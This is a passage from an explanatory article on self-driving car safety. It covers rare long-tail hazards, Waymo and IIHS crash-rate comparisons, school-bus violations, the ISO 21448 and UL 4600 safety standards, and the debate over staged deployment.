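The unseen part shrinks more slowly when the remaining kinds of hazard are rarer. The table compares two imaginary worlds with the same total rate of hazards. In both, developers drive a million miles and perfectly fix every kind of hazard they meet.

| | Few kinds of hazard | Many kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once in 100,000 miles | once in a billion miles |
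| Hazards before any fixes | one per 10,000 miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| Kinds met in a million miles | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Average rate of hazards after the fixes | one per 220 million miles | one per 10,010 miles |

In the second world, the vehicle is almost as dangerous after a million miles of driving and about 100 repairs as it was before. Halving the rate would take nearly 700 million miles. The developers can tell which world they are in by counting the kinds they met only once. They would almost certainly find none in the first world and about 100 in the second.

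Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that events on real roads have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they account for a large share of the risk. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but a driver who has stopped may go on in the first case and must wait for the worker in the second.

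He estimates that catching enough of these cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is an informed opinion, and he doesn't support it with a count of rare events. He also warns that retraining does not always repair a fault, so the table's assumption of perfect fixes is optimistic.

Koopman believes robotaxi companies have already stopped trying to train for everything and rely on remote staff for the rest. This works only if the vehicle detects when it needs help, the remote worker understands the scene and has the time and controls to resolve it, and the company keeps the worker's mistakes rare. Detecting the need for help is the hardest of these for a trained model, because it often reports high confidence on inputs unlike its training data.

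### What the fleet record shows

A vehicle can be safer than human drivers despite a heavy tail of rare situations, since human drivers also meet things they have never seen. Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those of people driving in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Its vehicles had about 3 of these more severe crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

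Waymo did this analysis itself, but its methods come from its peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the crash reports it used. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison. It also covers only surface streets, because Waymo considers its freeway miles too few to include.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (2026) covers 736 reported crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, since many minor crashes go unreported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower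 than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

The two studies agree closely on injuries, although their underlying figures are far apart.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
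| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS estimate. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area and did not add unreported crashes, but they left out Waymo's minor crashes. The two methods still give nearly the same overall reduction, which is good evidence that the reduction is real, although its exact size in any one city is much less certain.

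There is little independent evidence about crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The IIHS study included one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than people do does not make a vehicle "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are down by 82% too. These findings can't be applied to other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

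### A good average and a repeated failure

In December 2025, NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times in Austin. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the robotaxi was still in the road. The article also gave Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Both figures can be true because nobody was hurt in the 19 passes, so none could count as an injury crash.

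Even if children had been hurt, Waymo's average injury crash rate might hardly have changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus 10 times per million miles, drives past every time, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 passes. This would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.67, and the rate would still be 82% lower than that of human drivers. Over 271 million miles, though, the cars would have made about 2,700 illegal passes and injured two or three children.

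An average weights each situation by its share of the miles, so it hides a complete failure in a rare situation. Human drivers have such failures too, but the failures vary from person to person. Every car in a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake on the same day.

Testing one situation at a time also takes much less driving. By the rule of three, if a vehicle encounters 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Developers can stage many of those encounters on a closed course or in a simulator, though a staged bus may be easier to handle than a real one. They can't test for deaths in general this way, because deaths result from thousands of different situations.

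### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle the situation, as in the Cruise crash. It classifies driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cone in daylight, which the cart steers around | A person ahead, after a test has shown that the cart labels people "cone" |
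| Unknown | A parked wheelbarrow that nobody tested, which the cart happens to avoid | A person ahead, before anyone has thought of testing it |

Developers shrink the known unsafe group by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They shrink the unknown unsafe group by finding scenarios that belong in it, which makes them known. The manufacturer has to justify how much remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a number of miles that would be enough. The difficulty is that nobody can directly observe the size of the unknown unsafe group. The number of kinds of scenario seen only once gives a rough idea of how often something new turns up, but not of how often it will be dangerous.

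UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence linked by a structured chain of arguments. Developers start from what the whole vehicle must do to be safe, work out what each trained component must do, and show that each one does it. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and developers must keep it up to date afterwards, logging any event that contradicts it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of argument to AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train them.

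In a safety case for the cart, developers might argue that it will not hit anyone in the yard because its classifier is 99.8% accurate. A competent reviewer would ask how many of the test images showed people, and the argument would fail. Writing the argument down helps expose such gaps, but only if the reviewer thinks to ask about them. If neither the developers nor the reviewer thinks of smoke, the safety case can look complete without covering it.

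Companies must follow these standards only where a regulator or a contract requires it. In the United States, manufacturers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles drive. The European Union requires approval before sale. Under its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety evidence and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on safety after approval. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, takes a similar approach to cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, and UN negotiators have since drafted broader rules for automated driving.

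### Deploy in stages, or prove more first?

Supporters of staged deployment propose starting with a few vehicles in easy conditions, monitoring them closely, and expanding as the record grows. Their best argument is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared deploying vehicles only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that deploying earlier would prevent more harm. Waymo estimates that its own cars have already had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Some evidence can also come only from deployment, since no test programme will cover 273 million miles with each software version.

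Those who want stronger proof of safety answer that foreseeable faults should be found before vehicles reach public roads. Koopman points out that aviation became as safe as it is through standards, independent checks and repairs made before anyone was hurt. When the risk is spread across many rare situations, fixing faults one incident at a time removes little of it, while a growing fleet meets more of these situations every month. A bad crash can also destroy the expected benefit of early deployment. Teoh and colleagues note that the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

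Staged deployment can control the risk of frequent, minor events, including near misses and traffic violations that may warn of worse ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate after n miles without a failure could still be as high as 3/n per mile, so the next n miles could bring three failures on average. Three scraped bumpers would be acceptable for the sake of learning more, but three deaths would not, so evidence about rare and deadly events has to come from other sources before the first stage begins.

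The RAND comparison also depends on knowing that the vehicles are safer than people, which is the point in dispute. Waymo now has independent support for that claim, but a company entering its first city does not, and Waymo's record is not evidence about the new company's software. Such a company can still show in thousands of staged encounters that its vehicles stop for people, school buses and smoke. These tests take little time compared with the delay that worries supporters of early deployment.

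Staged deployment is safe only if monitoring works, and in Tempe it did not. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents and then read them one by one. They recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, with and without a human driver. Until companies do, a regulator cannot tell whether a fleet's crash rate is rising or its cars are driving more.
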